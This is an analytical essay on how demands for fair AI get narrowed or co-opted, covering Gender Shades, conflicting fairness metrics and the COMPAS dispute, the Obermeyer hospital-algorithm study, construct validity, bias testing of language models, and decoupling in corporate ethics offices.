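Co-optation is harder to separate from compromise, since in both cases people get less than they asked for. Suppose tenants ask their landlord to remove a face scanner from the front door. After negotiating, they agree that the scanner can stay if the landlord deletes the images every night and gives a key to anyone who prefers one. This is a compromise because the tenants helped choose the terms and got something they wanted, and everyone knows what they gave up. Now suppose the landlord instead buys a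 scanner that recognises tenants of every skin colour equally well, and thanks the tenants for helping to make the building fairer. He has co-opted their demand, because he chose the concession himself and the request to remove the scanner is no longer being discussed.

A compromise can be hard to tell from a takeover, because tired tenants may agree to a bad deal and a landlord may impose a good one. It helps to ask who chose which part of the demand to grant, and whether people still recognise the rest as a demand that someone refused.

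### From complaint to improved product

In AI the landlord's response has a fairly regular form, with four steps.

Vendors tend to pick the demands they can meet while still selling their software, such as equal error rates. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined this selection through a close reading of prominent statements on ethical AI. They concluded that the statements "co-opt the language of some critics" and fit it into a narrow view of ethics that experts control. The statements mostly treat ethical problems as design problems, so they cover how to build a system well and rarely mention the option of not building it. The researchers studied the texts and not the meetings that produced them, so they can show what is missing but not who wanted it left out.

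Companies were not alone in choosing to focus on fairness, understood as the absence of discrimination between groups. Narayanan gives a separate reason why each of the other parties was drawn to it. Computer scientists could work on a clean mathematical problem without considering the institution around the system. Legal scholars found new puzzles in established anti-discrimination law. Journalists had a story that readers grasped at once, whereas a missing right of appeal can be just as serious but rarely provokes the same reaction. Civil rights groups found that biased software made old inequalities newsworthy again, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions.

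Some advocates also thought fairness offered a way around American politics. Redistribution is a partisan subject in the United States, and a technical standard seemed like something experts could settle out of public view. Narayanan, who thinks such questions belong to democratic politics, calls this a mirage. He recalls that the researcher Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness projects might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. Narayanan belonged to this community for years before moving to other work, and he admits that he is generalizing. Still, his account explains how a narrow demand could prevail even though hardly anyone had set out to narrow it.

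Movements have their own reasons to ask for less. In Gamson's data, groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. According to Giugni, Steedly and Foley reanalysed the data and found that success was most closely related to having goals that did not involve displacing the opponent. Campaigners who ask for a system to be corrected therefore probably have a better chance of success than those who want it gone.

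American insurers recast a demand for justice as a technical problem decades before anyone spoke of responsible AI. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) summarises Rodrigo Ochigame's research on this history. When civil rights and feminist activists objected to the way insurers sorted customers into risk classes, the industry answered that fairness was a complex, objective matter of statistics, and used that answer to evade regulation. The argument then turned to whether the predictions were accurate. For example, a woman who objected to paying more towards her pension because women live longer on average would be told that the life tables were correct, even though her objection was not about their accuracy.

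The same substitution occurs when critics find bias in software that distributes social benefits. According to Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, people in the technology industry often propose more accurate and more complex software, and rarely cheaper housing or more equal incomes. This criticism is a little unfair to the industry, since a software vendor cannot build public housing or change the tax system. The government that bought the software can do both, and the substitution succeeds when officials accept the vendor's repair as their own answer. Parviainen adds, drawing on political theory, that declaring one's activity ethical or scientific instead of political is itself an effective way of doing politics.

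**Solving the problem.** The work at this stage is often honest and useful. Narayanan lists a few organisations that found discrimination in a system and acted on it. Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements, and police in the United Kingdom altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Amazon scrapped a program for screening job applications because it was biased by gender. Narayanan thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and sometimes the threat of legal action.

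**Taking credit for the original demand.** The company then describes a narrow result with a broad word. Its engineers have equalised one error rate, and the company calls the product "fair" or "inclusive" in its press release. The claim may be true, since the product is now fairer in the engineers' sense, but anyone who keeps objecting starts to look hard to please. A company can avoid this step with little effort by publishing the result with a list of the objections it did not address.

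### Gender Shades

The best-documented example concerns software that analyses faces. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that a face-tracking program could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*. It tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman.

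The usual collections of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so a product could score well on them while failing on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each face on dermatologists' six-point scale of skin types, counting the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker. They compared the products' errors for each combination of skin type and sex.

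Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. The last column of the table gives their new figures for darker-skinned women.

| Share of faces misclassified | Lighter men, first test | Lighter women, first test | Darker men, first test | Darker women, first test | Darker women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
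| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

In the first test, Microsoft's product classified nearly 94 per cent of all faces correctly but misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five, which a buyer who saw only the overall figure would not have known. The products of the three vendors named in that study improved greatly and quickly afterwards. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found that they misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively. This suggests that being named in public prompted the three vendors to improve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products earlier, and because the named vendors knew what kind of test to prepare for.

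To make such a product work on darker faces, engineers generally need more pictures of darker faces. Microsoft reported in 2018 that it had expanded its training data. In January 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a set of descriptions and measurements of about a million faces, which it offered to researchers to help make face recognition fairer. The photographs came from the sharing site Flickr, where their owners had posted them under licences that allowed reuse. In March, NBC News reported that photographers and the people they had photographed had not known that IBM was using the pictures. IBM was willing to remove a photograph if the photographer sent a link to it, but it had not published a list of the pictures it was using. People in Illinois later sued the company under the state's biometric privacy law.

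In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contract workers collecting face scans for Google had offered people $5 gift cards to take part, so that a new Google phone would unlock reliably for people with dark skin. Some of the workers said that supervisors had sent a team to Atlanta to look for homeless Black people, and had encouraged workers to hide that they were recording faces. These details come mainly from the workers, but Google confirmed the purpose, saying that it wanted a secure feature that worked fairly across skin tones. It suspended the project and began an investigation.

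Weinberg surveyed 58 critical works on technical fairness fixes and found recurring themes that included data collection without consent and "predatory inclusion", which means bringing a disadvantaged group into a system on terms that harm it. Both apply to this case, where the original complaint was that dark-skinned people were missing from the data and the response was to collect images of their faces as cheaply as possible.

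Whether the vendors met the demand depends on what was being demanded. If it was equal accuracy, Microsoft and Face++ closed most of the gap and IBM closed about half, but only for guessing a person's sex. On the separate problem of recognising who somebody is, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in December 2019 that many face-matching algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

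*Diversity in Faces* left people who wanted control over the use of their own faces worse off. Some people had never wanted facial recognition to be more accurate. In the 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had no reason to help the state recognise and watch them. For Hassein, each improvement in the table is a loss. Many transgender people also objected to having a machine guess their gender, however accurate it was. Microsoft did not announce that it would withdraw that feature until 2022, four years after improving its accuracy.

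In Gamson's terms, the same study led to a nearly full response on equal accuracy and to co-optation on surveillance. Buolamwini and Gebru were not co-opted themselves, and both later pressed for limits on how companies and police use the technology. In 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused some sales of it.

### Do small fixes forestall larger reform?

Many critics think that such fixes do more than fall short. On their view, an improved product makes it less likely that anyone will ever get rid of the practice. The argument needs four premises:

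1. Public pressure for reform is limited, and it weakens once people believe that someone has dealt with the problem.
2. A technical fix leads people to believe this even though the practice continues.
3. Without the fix, the pressure would have lasted and would have won a larger reform.
4. The larger reform would have been worth more than the fix, even after counting the harm done to people during the wait.

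If all four claims are true, people would be better off refusing the fix. Someone who accepts only the first two can still regret how companies advertise their fixes, but has no reason to refuse them.

The second premise has some support. Narayanan describes fairness work on hiring software as "a bandage for a bandage". Employers use the software to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose good staff, and the audits then draw attention to bias in the software instead of to the hiring. A more direct example comes from face recognition. In January 2020 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, used NIST's data to argue in *The Critics Were Wrong* that the best face recognition algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. Campaigners who had opposed the technology mainly because of its errors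 now had to explain why they still opposed it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a counterfactual. Narayanan says that many scholars assert or imply it but that it is "hard to test empirically". Nobody can observe the same city in the same year with and without the fix. Comparing different cities or companies doesn't help much, because companies tend to offer fixes where the pressure on them is greatest, which is also where reform is most likely. A researcher could therefore find that fixes and reforms occur together, even if every fix had made reform less likely.

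Scholars have disagreed about why older movements succeeded. Gamson had a full record of what happened to the 53 groups he studied, and he attributed their success largely to their organisation and tactics. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that neither had any effect. He pointed to national crises instead, as Giugni recounts, and several other scholars joined the dispute. Their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about anyone who claims to know why a particular reform didn't happen. Goldstone's conclusion would also weaken the third premise, because if large reforms mostly depend on a crisis, a better classifier does little to bring them about or prevent them.

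The aftermath of *Gender Shades* offers rough and mixed evidence on whether technical fixes weaken demands for reform. Pressure for reform continued after vendors improved their software. In May 2019, four months after the re-audit appeared, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using face recognition, and several other cities soon did the same. In Virginia, by contrast, equal accuracy became one of the conditions for letting police use the technology again. A 2021 state law stopped local police from using it without specific authorisation from the legislature. A year later the legislature let them use it again, provided the software reached 98 per cent accuracy in NIST's tests and varied little between demographic groups. But legislators were also worried about crime at the time and might have relaxed the law anyway.

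The fourth premise raises the question of who has to wait. A woman whom a faulty system turns away would benefit from an immediate repair, and people the system already recognises can easily tell her to hold out for something better. Narayanan has heard similar impatience among fairness researchers, some of whom say that marginalised communities have suffered discrimination for too long to wait for public opinion to change. He thinks refusing to wait is bad strategy, whatever its moral merits, because the public will fiercely resist measures it dislikes.

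The rival view is that small victories lead to larger ones. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued in *Small Wins* (1984) that a concrete, finished result of moderate importance attracts allies, deters opponents and makes the next request easier to grant. *Gender Shades* partly supports this view. It gave campaigners for bans definite numbers to cite, and Buolamwini soon testified to Congress about face recognition in general. But Weick also warned that small wins do not add up in a straight line towards a goal, and the Virginia case shows how a demand for accuracy can lead back to the practice that other campaigners wanted to end.

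The size of a fix may matter less than what it allows people to do next. In *Strategy for Labor*, first published in French in 1964, the social theorist André Gorz argued that some modest reforms only help an existing system run, while others give the people who demanded them more power in the next dispute. A retrained classifier is the first kind. A right to refuse a face scan is also modest, but people could use it repeatedly, even against a scanner that works perfectly. Raji and Buolamwini could repeat the test only because the vendors sold access to their products over the internet. The vendors had no obligation to continue, and a duty to keep their products open to testing would have given critics a power that the lower error rates did not.

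## How justice becomes a number

*Gender Shades* counted one kind of mistake, a face assigned to the wrong sex. Software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime can make two kinds. It can flag someone who would not have committed one, or miss someone who does. A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups, so whoever picks the metric decides which mistakes to count.

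### Four counts and the rates they give

Suppose a county scores everyone it arrests and flags people above a cut-off as high risk. After two years, its analysts sort everyone scored into four groups and count the people in each. True positives (TP) were flagged and reoffended. False positives (FP) were flagged but did not reoffend. False negatives (FN) were not flagged but reoffended, and true negatives (TN) were not flagged and did not reoffend. The common metrics compare rates calculated from these counts.

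| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Rate for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | The share of all people whom the tool flags | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people who do not reoffend, the share whom the tool flags | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal false negative rates | Among people who reoffend, the share whom the tool misses | FNR = FN / (FN + TP) |
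| Equal predictive value | Among people whom the tool flags, the share who reoffend | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) |

A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge who sees only the label needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, which equal predictive value provides. Selection-rate parity suits hiring or university admissions, where an institution may want or be legally required to take people from different groups in equal proportion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds this criterion hard to justify for predicting reoffending and leaves it out of her analysis.

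### Why the rates conflict

A county usually can't make all of these rates equal, though it might reasonably want to. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

Take a group of N people and call the share who reoffend p, the group's base rate. The tool misses a fraction FNR of the people who reoffend and correctly flags the rest:

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so the number of people flagged by mistake follows from the number flagged correctly:

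FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides these mistakes by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is (1 − p) × N. Putting the pieces together, N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In Chouldechova's identity, if two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates (p), only the term p/(1 − p) differs between them. The group with the higher base rate therefore has a higher false positive rate. All three measures can be equal across the groups if the base rates are equal or if the tool never raises a false alarm.

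Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a base rate of 50 per cent in group A and 25 per cent in group B. The tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged (TP) | 300 | 150 |
| Missed (FN) | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged by mistake (FP) | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly left alone (TN) | 300 | 650 |
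| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, although the PPV is 60 per cent in both groups. Suppose the engineers lower group A's false positive rate to 13.3 per cent to match group B's. If they keep PPV at 60 per cent, the tool can catch only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders. If it somehow still catches 300, PPV in group A rises to 82 per cent, and a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

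The same arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and the PPVs and false negative rates that ProPublica reported, the identity gives false positive rates of about 44 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, close to ProPublica's own figures of 45 and 23. Because the base rates differed, a high-risk label that was nearly as likely to be correct for one group as for the other had to come with unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

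The result holds regardless of why the base rates differ. "Reoffending" here means a new arrest, so heavier policing of group A's neighbourhoods would raise its p even if its members behaved no differently. A vendor who cites the theorem to show that unequal errors are unavoidable has therefore shown only that they follow from the arrest records, which may be part of what people are complaining about.

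Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates affect people under a simple policy that gives everyone the tool flags a longer penalty. Suppose flagged people spend 30 days in jail and everyone else goes home at once. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A would spend an average of 12 days in jail and those in group B an average of 4. If a flag brought extra help instead of jail, group A would have the advantage, so nobody can tell from the error rates alone which group a tool harms.

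### What the metrics can express

People who ask for fair AI may want equal rates, a different distribution of outcomes, a way to question decisions, or an end to the system's use. Fairness metrics capture some of these demands better than others.

| | Equal rates | Different distribution | Explanation and appeal | No use at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection-rate parity** | Yes | Partly: the gap between groups, but not the total | No | No |
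| **Equal false positive and negative rates** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Equal predictive value** | Only that a flag means the same thing | No | No | No |

Selection-rate parity comes closest to a demand about distribution, but only where the flag determines what happens to people. It also doesn't depend on how many people are jailed in total. Selection rates and false positive rates would both be equal across groups if the county jailed everyone, at 100 per cent, or released everyone, at zero. Neither parity metric distinguishes between these outcomes, although someone who objects to jailing people on predictions sees a great moral difference between them.

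The limitation comes from comparing groups, since the underlying counts can still be useful. In the example, the tool mistakenly flags 300 people across groups A and B. An opponent of pretrial detention could cite that total regardless of how it splits between them.

### What goes missing on the way

Suppose a man with a high risk score spends two weeks in jail and loses his job. His sister tells the county that the scoring tool is unjust, and the county replies that it has equalised the false positive rates. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains how an honest analyst could give this kind of answer. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. When the goal is fairness, they may ignore things that fairness depends on. The paper names five such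 "traps".

A judge jailed the sister's brother, but the county's calculation leaves the judge out. This is the **framing trap**, which means failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless defendants in each of two groups, and a judge always follows it for the first group but only half the time for the second. 20 per cent of harmless defendants in the first group go to jail, compared with 10 per cent in the second, even though the vendor's guarantee about the software is accurate.

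The county may also have bought its fairness software from a company that first built it for lenders. Programmers value reusable code, and predicting a missed loan payment looks to them much like predicting a crime. The **portability trap** is to assume that a solution from one setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues recall French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Even two courts may differ enough that a definition of fairness suits only one.

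In the **formalism trap**, people treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons why it can't be. Fairness is partly procedural. In the United States, firing a woman because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Fairness also depends on context. An employer screening CVs can correct a false positive at the interview, but a rejected candidate never gets that far, so false negatives matter more in hiring. In a criminal court, false positives may matter more because they keep people locked up. Finally, people have a right to keep arguing about what fairness requires, and fixing a definition in code favors one side of that argument.

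Selbst and colleagues connect this trap to an idea from the sociology of technology, "closure by redefinition", in which people declare a problem solved after replacing it with one they know how to solve. Much co-optation works this way. The county can sincerely tell the sister that it has dealt with unfairness, because its staff now use "unfairness" to mean a gap in error rates.

A score may also change the court that adopts it. Overlooking this is called the **ripple effect trap**. Judges punish people for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation. If they see a number for dangerousness at every hearing but none for anything else, they may come to give dangerousness more weight. People also use new equipment in existing struggles. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the pictures.

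The last is the **solutionism trap**, the failure to notice that the best answer may involve no technology. An analyst who starts from the software and adds more and more of its surroundings may end up with an excellent model of the court, but this procedure never requires anyone to ask whether the county should have bought the tool.

Selbst and colleagues belong to the field they criticise and call most of its individual papers excellent on their own terms. They admit that no designer can model a whole society, and suggest modelling at least one social element as well as the technical one. This is practical, but a company can comply by choosing whichever social element causes it the least trouble.

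### Whether a measure deserves its name

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow from the social sciences a more exact way of finding what is missing. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as risk, need or a teacher's effectiveness. People measure it by choosing things they can observe and assuming these are connected to it. Construct validity is how well the result captures what it is named for. Reliability, a separate property, is whether similar inputs give similar results.

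Many American school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably did not change that much, so the ratings look unreliable. Britain's Universal Credit system was also unreliable, even though it only added up wages. It counted income over rolling one-month periods, so the total could depend on the day a claimant's period began. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would receive less help.

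Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven questions:

- **Face validity:** do the results look plausible?
- **Content validity:** do they cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else?
- **Convergent validity:** do they agree with other measures of the same thing that people have already tested?
- **Discriminant validity:** do they accidentally pick up something else?
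- **Predictive validity:** do they predict related facts that the designers did not use to build them?
- **Hypothesis validity:** do they support hypotheses of interest about the construct?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens to people when an institution uses them?

Arrests are a poor measure of crime in several ways. The count includes false arrests and omits every crime that leads to no arrest. Agreement with similar tools is weak evidence that a risk tool predicts crime, since all of them may be predicting arrests instead. When a court acts on the scores, past policing affects whom it detains.

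Fairness is a construct too, and people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that equal error rates and equal predictive value express different ideas of fairness, so the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about values, even though both sides argued in statistics. Settling such a dispute in formulas shuts out the people the decision affects most. The sister could say whether she cares more about avoiding false alarms or about a label meaning the same thing for everyone, but only if somebody explains the choice to her in words.

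### The hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Asking whether a measure matches its name can also lead to a technical change that helps people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

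Unusually, a large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked whether the same score meant the same cost regardless of race would have found little wrong.

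The programme was for sick people, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. This happened because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty with transport, time off work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. When a patient couldn't get to a specialist, nobody billed for the visit, so the software rated the patient as healthier.

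To show how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, so it measures the disparity but does not forecast what a new algorithm would achieve.

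They tested that separately by training three models the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
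| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients were also sicker overall, but their care cost less.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then trained a version to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to put improvements into a future version of the product. These results come from tests on existing records, so they do not show how many patients later received better care.

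According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, New York officials responded to the study by asking UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm as Impact Pro, to show that it did not discriminate.

Changing what the software predicts is different from tuning a metric. If the hospital had kept the cost predictions and lowered the cut-off for Black patients until the selection rates matched, more Black patients would have entered the programme. But the software would still have ranked patients by predicted cost, and a very ill woman who rarely saw a doctor would have stayed near the bottom of the list. The new target moved her up because it was closer to the programme's purpose. It did not help her reach a specialist or add places to the programme, and most of the demand for equal access to medicine remained unmet.

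This repair also depended on conditions that often don't hold. The hospital could compare the bills with blood tests and diagnoses, which reflected need much more closely, though imperfectly, because doctors can only record illnesses in patients they see. A court that wants to predict crime instead of arrests has no comparable second set of records. Patients also generally want extra nursing, but defendants don't want to be detained, however accurately a tool selects them.

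*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later used the case to test whether such errors could be found with less data. It reports that a method called AEquity could identify the less biased target from 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital problem and examines the choice of inputs as well as the choice of target. For example, distance from a clinic might help to predict low spending without being a sign of good health.

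### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

A category error is giving a thing a property that things of its kind can't have, such as a colour to Tuesday. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues used the phrase for calling technology fair without regard to its social setting. Narayanan later built an essay around the idea, with a case that rests on three premises. The best replies weaken some of these premises more than others.

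**A model's statistical properties are a poor guide to how it affects people.** The main evidence is that people decide how to act on its scores. Judges in Kentucky responded differently to the same tool. Judges also override scores for moral reasons that the designers ignored, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. One study that Narayanan cites found that 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it.

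The hospital study is a good reply because it measured how much doctors changed who got help. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled in the programme. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2 per cent. Doctors had discretion but seem to have corrected little of the software's bias, so the software's statistical properties were a good guide to who got help in this hospital. That is not true of every institution, so it has to be checked in each case.

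In the textbook he co-wrote, Narayanan also concedes that equal error rates are a meaningful metric. He and his co-authors say that any fairness metric is at best a diagnostic, a warning that the whole decision-making system may be discriminatory, and that nobody should treat it as a target. But a diagnostic is useful only if it has some connection with the condition, as fever often goes with infection. If error rates can warn of discrimination, they can't be as detached from people's outcomes as the premise suggests.

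**Comparing scores between groups misses many harms.** Narayanan gives the example of software that scores job applicants from recorded videos. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind an applicant, one such product gave the same video a much higher score. Employers mostly use these products for low-paid work such as retail and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. This treats applicants for different jobs unequally, but a metric that compares applicants within one system can't detect it. Applicants may also find it degrading to perform for a machine, even if every group gets the same scores.

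This premise is hard to dispute, but its conclusion is weaker than it may appear, because a metric that misses some harms can still detect others. The benefit fraud scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021 shows how harms overlap. Narayanan uses it as a case of people accused without a chance to appeal. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) describes it as discrimination against minorities, in which the state wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Both descriptions can be right. Hearings for each family might not have revealed the pattern of discrimination, although equal error rates would not have given any family a hearing.

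Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues make a broader case for measurement in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They accept that technical work often takes existing institutions for granted, but argue that computing can still serve people who want fundamental change, in four ways. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it. It can make officials state exactly what they want to achieve. It can disprove claims about what technology can do, such as a vendor's promise of fairness in every sense, which the incompatibility result rules out. And it can draw attention to an old injustice through a new example. Narayanan accepts the last of these, although officials may then fix the example without addressing the injustice.

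The choice of remedy is political. No formula can determine how far Amazon should make up for residential segregation. Narayanan adds the example of organ transplants, where officials must weigh the number of lives saved against other ideas of who deserves an organ. He says that the move to algorithms gave priority to total benefit, apparently without much public debate. He draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that officials rarely rank their values before choosing a policy and instead discover what they value by choosing between particular policies. Software needs a goal specified in advance, so the decision can fall to a programmer with no authority to make it.

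Watson and colleagues agree that formulas can't settle such questions, but they think refusing to use numbers makes the choice harder to see. They quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who ask us to plot every possible model by its accuracy and its fairness. Nobody should use a model that is worse than another on both measures. The remaining models form a frontier, along which improving one measure worsens the other. Anyone who picks a model on the frontier has given fairness a weight, whether or not they meant to.

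This is a strong argument for publishing the trade-off, but the hospital case shows a gap in it. The frontier depends on what the designers chose to predict. Choosing sicker patients appears to reduce accuracy when accuracy means predicting cost, but improves it when accuracy means predicting illness. People therefore need a say in the target as well as the trade-off, and a vendor has usually chosen the target before it shows them a graph.

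Watson and colleagues also ask critics to compare a system with the realistic alternative, which may be a prejudiced official or a rigid set of rules. They call opposing AI "on principle" nonsensical in pragmatist terms, but accept that people should oppose its use for unethical purposes. That exception covers more than they seem to notice. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed is objecting to a purpose, so they don't have to show that judges predict better than the system.

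Together, the premises establish that nobody can certify a decision-making system as fair by examining its software alone. They do not establish that it is meaningless to call a model fair or unfair, and Narayanan's own use of metrics as diagnostics is hard to reconcile with that stronger claim. "Category error" fairly describes what a vendor does when it equalises one rate and advertises a just product, but not what an investigator does when they find unequal rates and look for the cause.

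Bias-testing software from large companies makes the vendor's mistake easy. Microsoft warns in its toolkit paper that "it is not possible to fully 'debias' a system". Watson and colleagues assume, without giving evidence, that most users never read such papers. If they are right, a company could publish every necessary caution and still leave its customers believing the problem is solved.

### Testing language models

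Narayanan leaves generative AI out of his argument. The metrics are harder to apply there, because the same chatbot may draft letters, give medical advice and rank job applicants, and often nobody records the right answers needed to count false positives. Testers often write prompts that differ only in a name or a group, and compare the replies.

A bias test is unreliable if small changes in wording reverse its result, and invalid if it consistently measures the wrong thing. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains why testers should find out which problem a test has. An invalid test may still be a good measure of some other bias, while an unreliable one may be based on a sound idea and need only better questions.

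In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that a simple test for hiring bias could misrepresent how a language model behaves in realistic use. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate removed racial and gender differences in its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, so a tester who looks for bias in only one direction can miss it.

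Testers also use language models to grade other models' replies, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. If a grading model always marks down replies written in a regional dialect, it will give the same grades every time, and a developer who checks only for consistency will trust them.

Measuring fairness first requires deciding what a fair reply would be. Angelina Wang and colleagues argued in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that most fairness work on language models rewards treating every group alike, even where the groups' situations differ. American law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer misinforms one of them. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on about 16,000 questions written to check whether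 models recognise when a difference matters. They found that this ability is separate from what the usual tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias can make it worse. A developer that trains a model to ignore group differences could therefore truthfully report progress towards equality while making the model less useful to people asking for equity.

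## Ethics offices and checklists inside companies

Many technology companies have set up ethics offices to choose fairness metrics, run the tests and decide what happens when a product fails. They have also adopted principles, review boards and checklists. These arrangements can change a company's products or leave them as they were. Sociologists call the second outcome "decoupling", a term they used long before companies hired people to work on AI ethics.

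### Rules on paper

In 1977 the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt rules and departments because outsiders expect to see them. Staff then carry on much as before, since following the rules closely might get in the way of the work. This gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice is called decoupling. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school may pay little attention to pupils' results, so nobody finds out whether the policy works.

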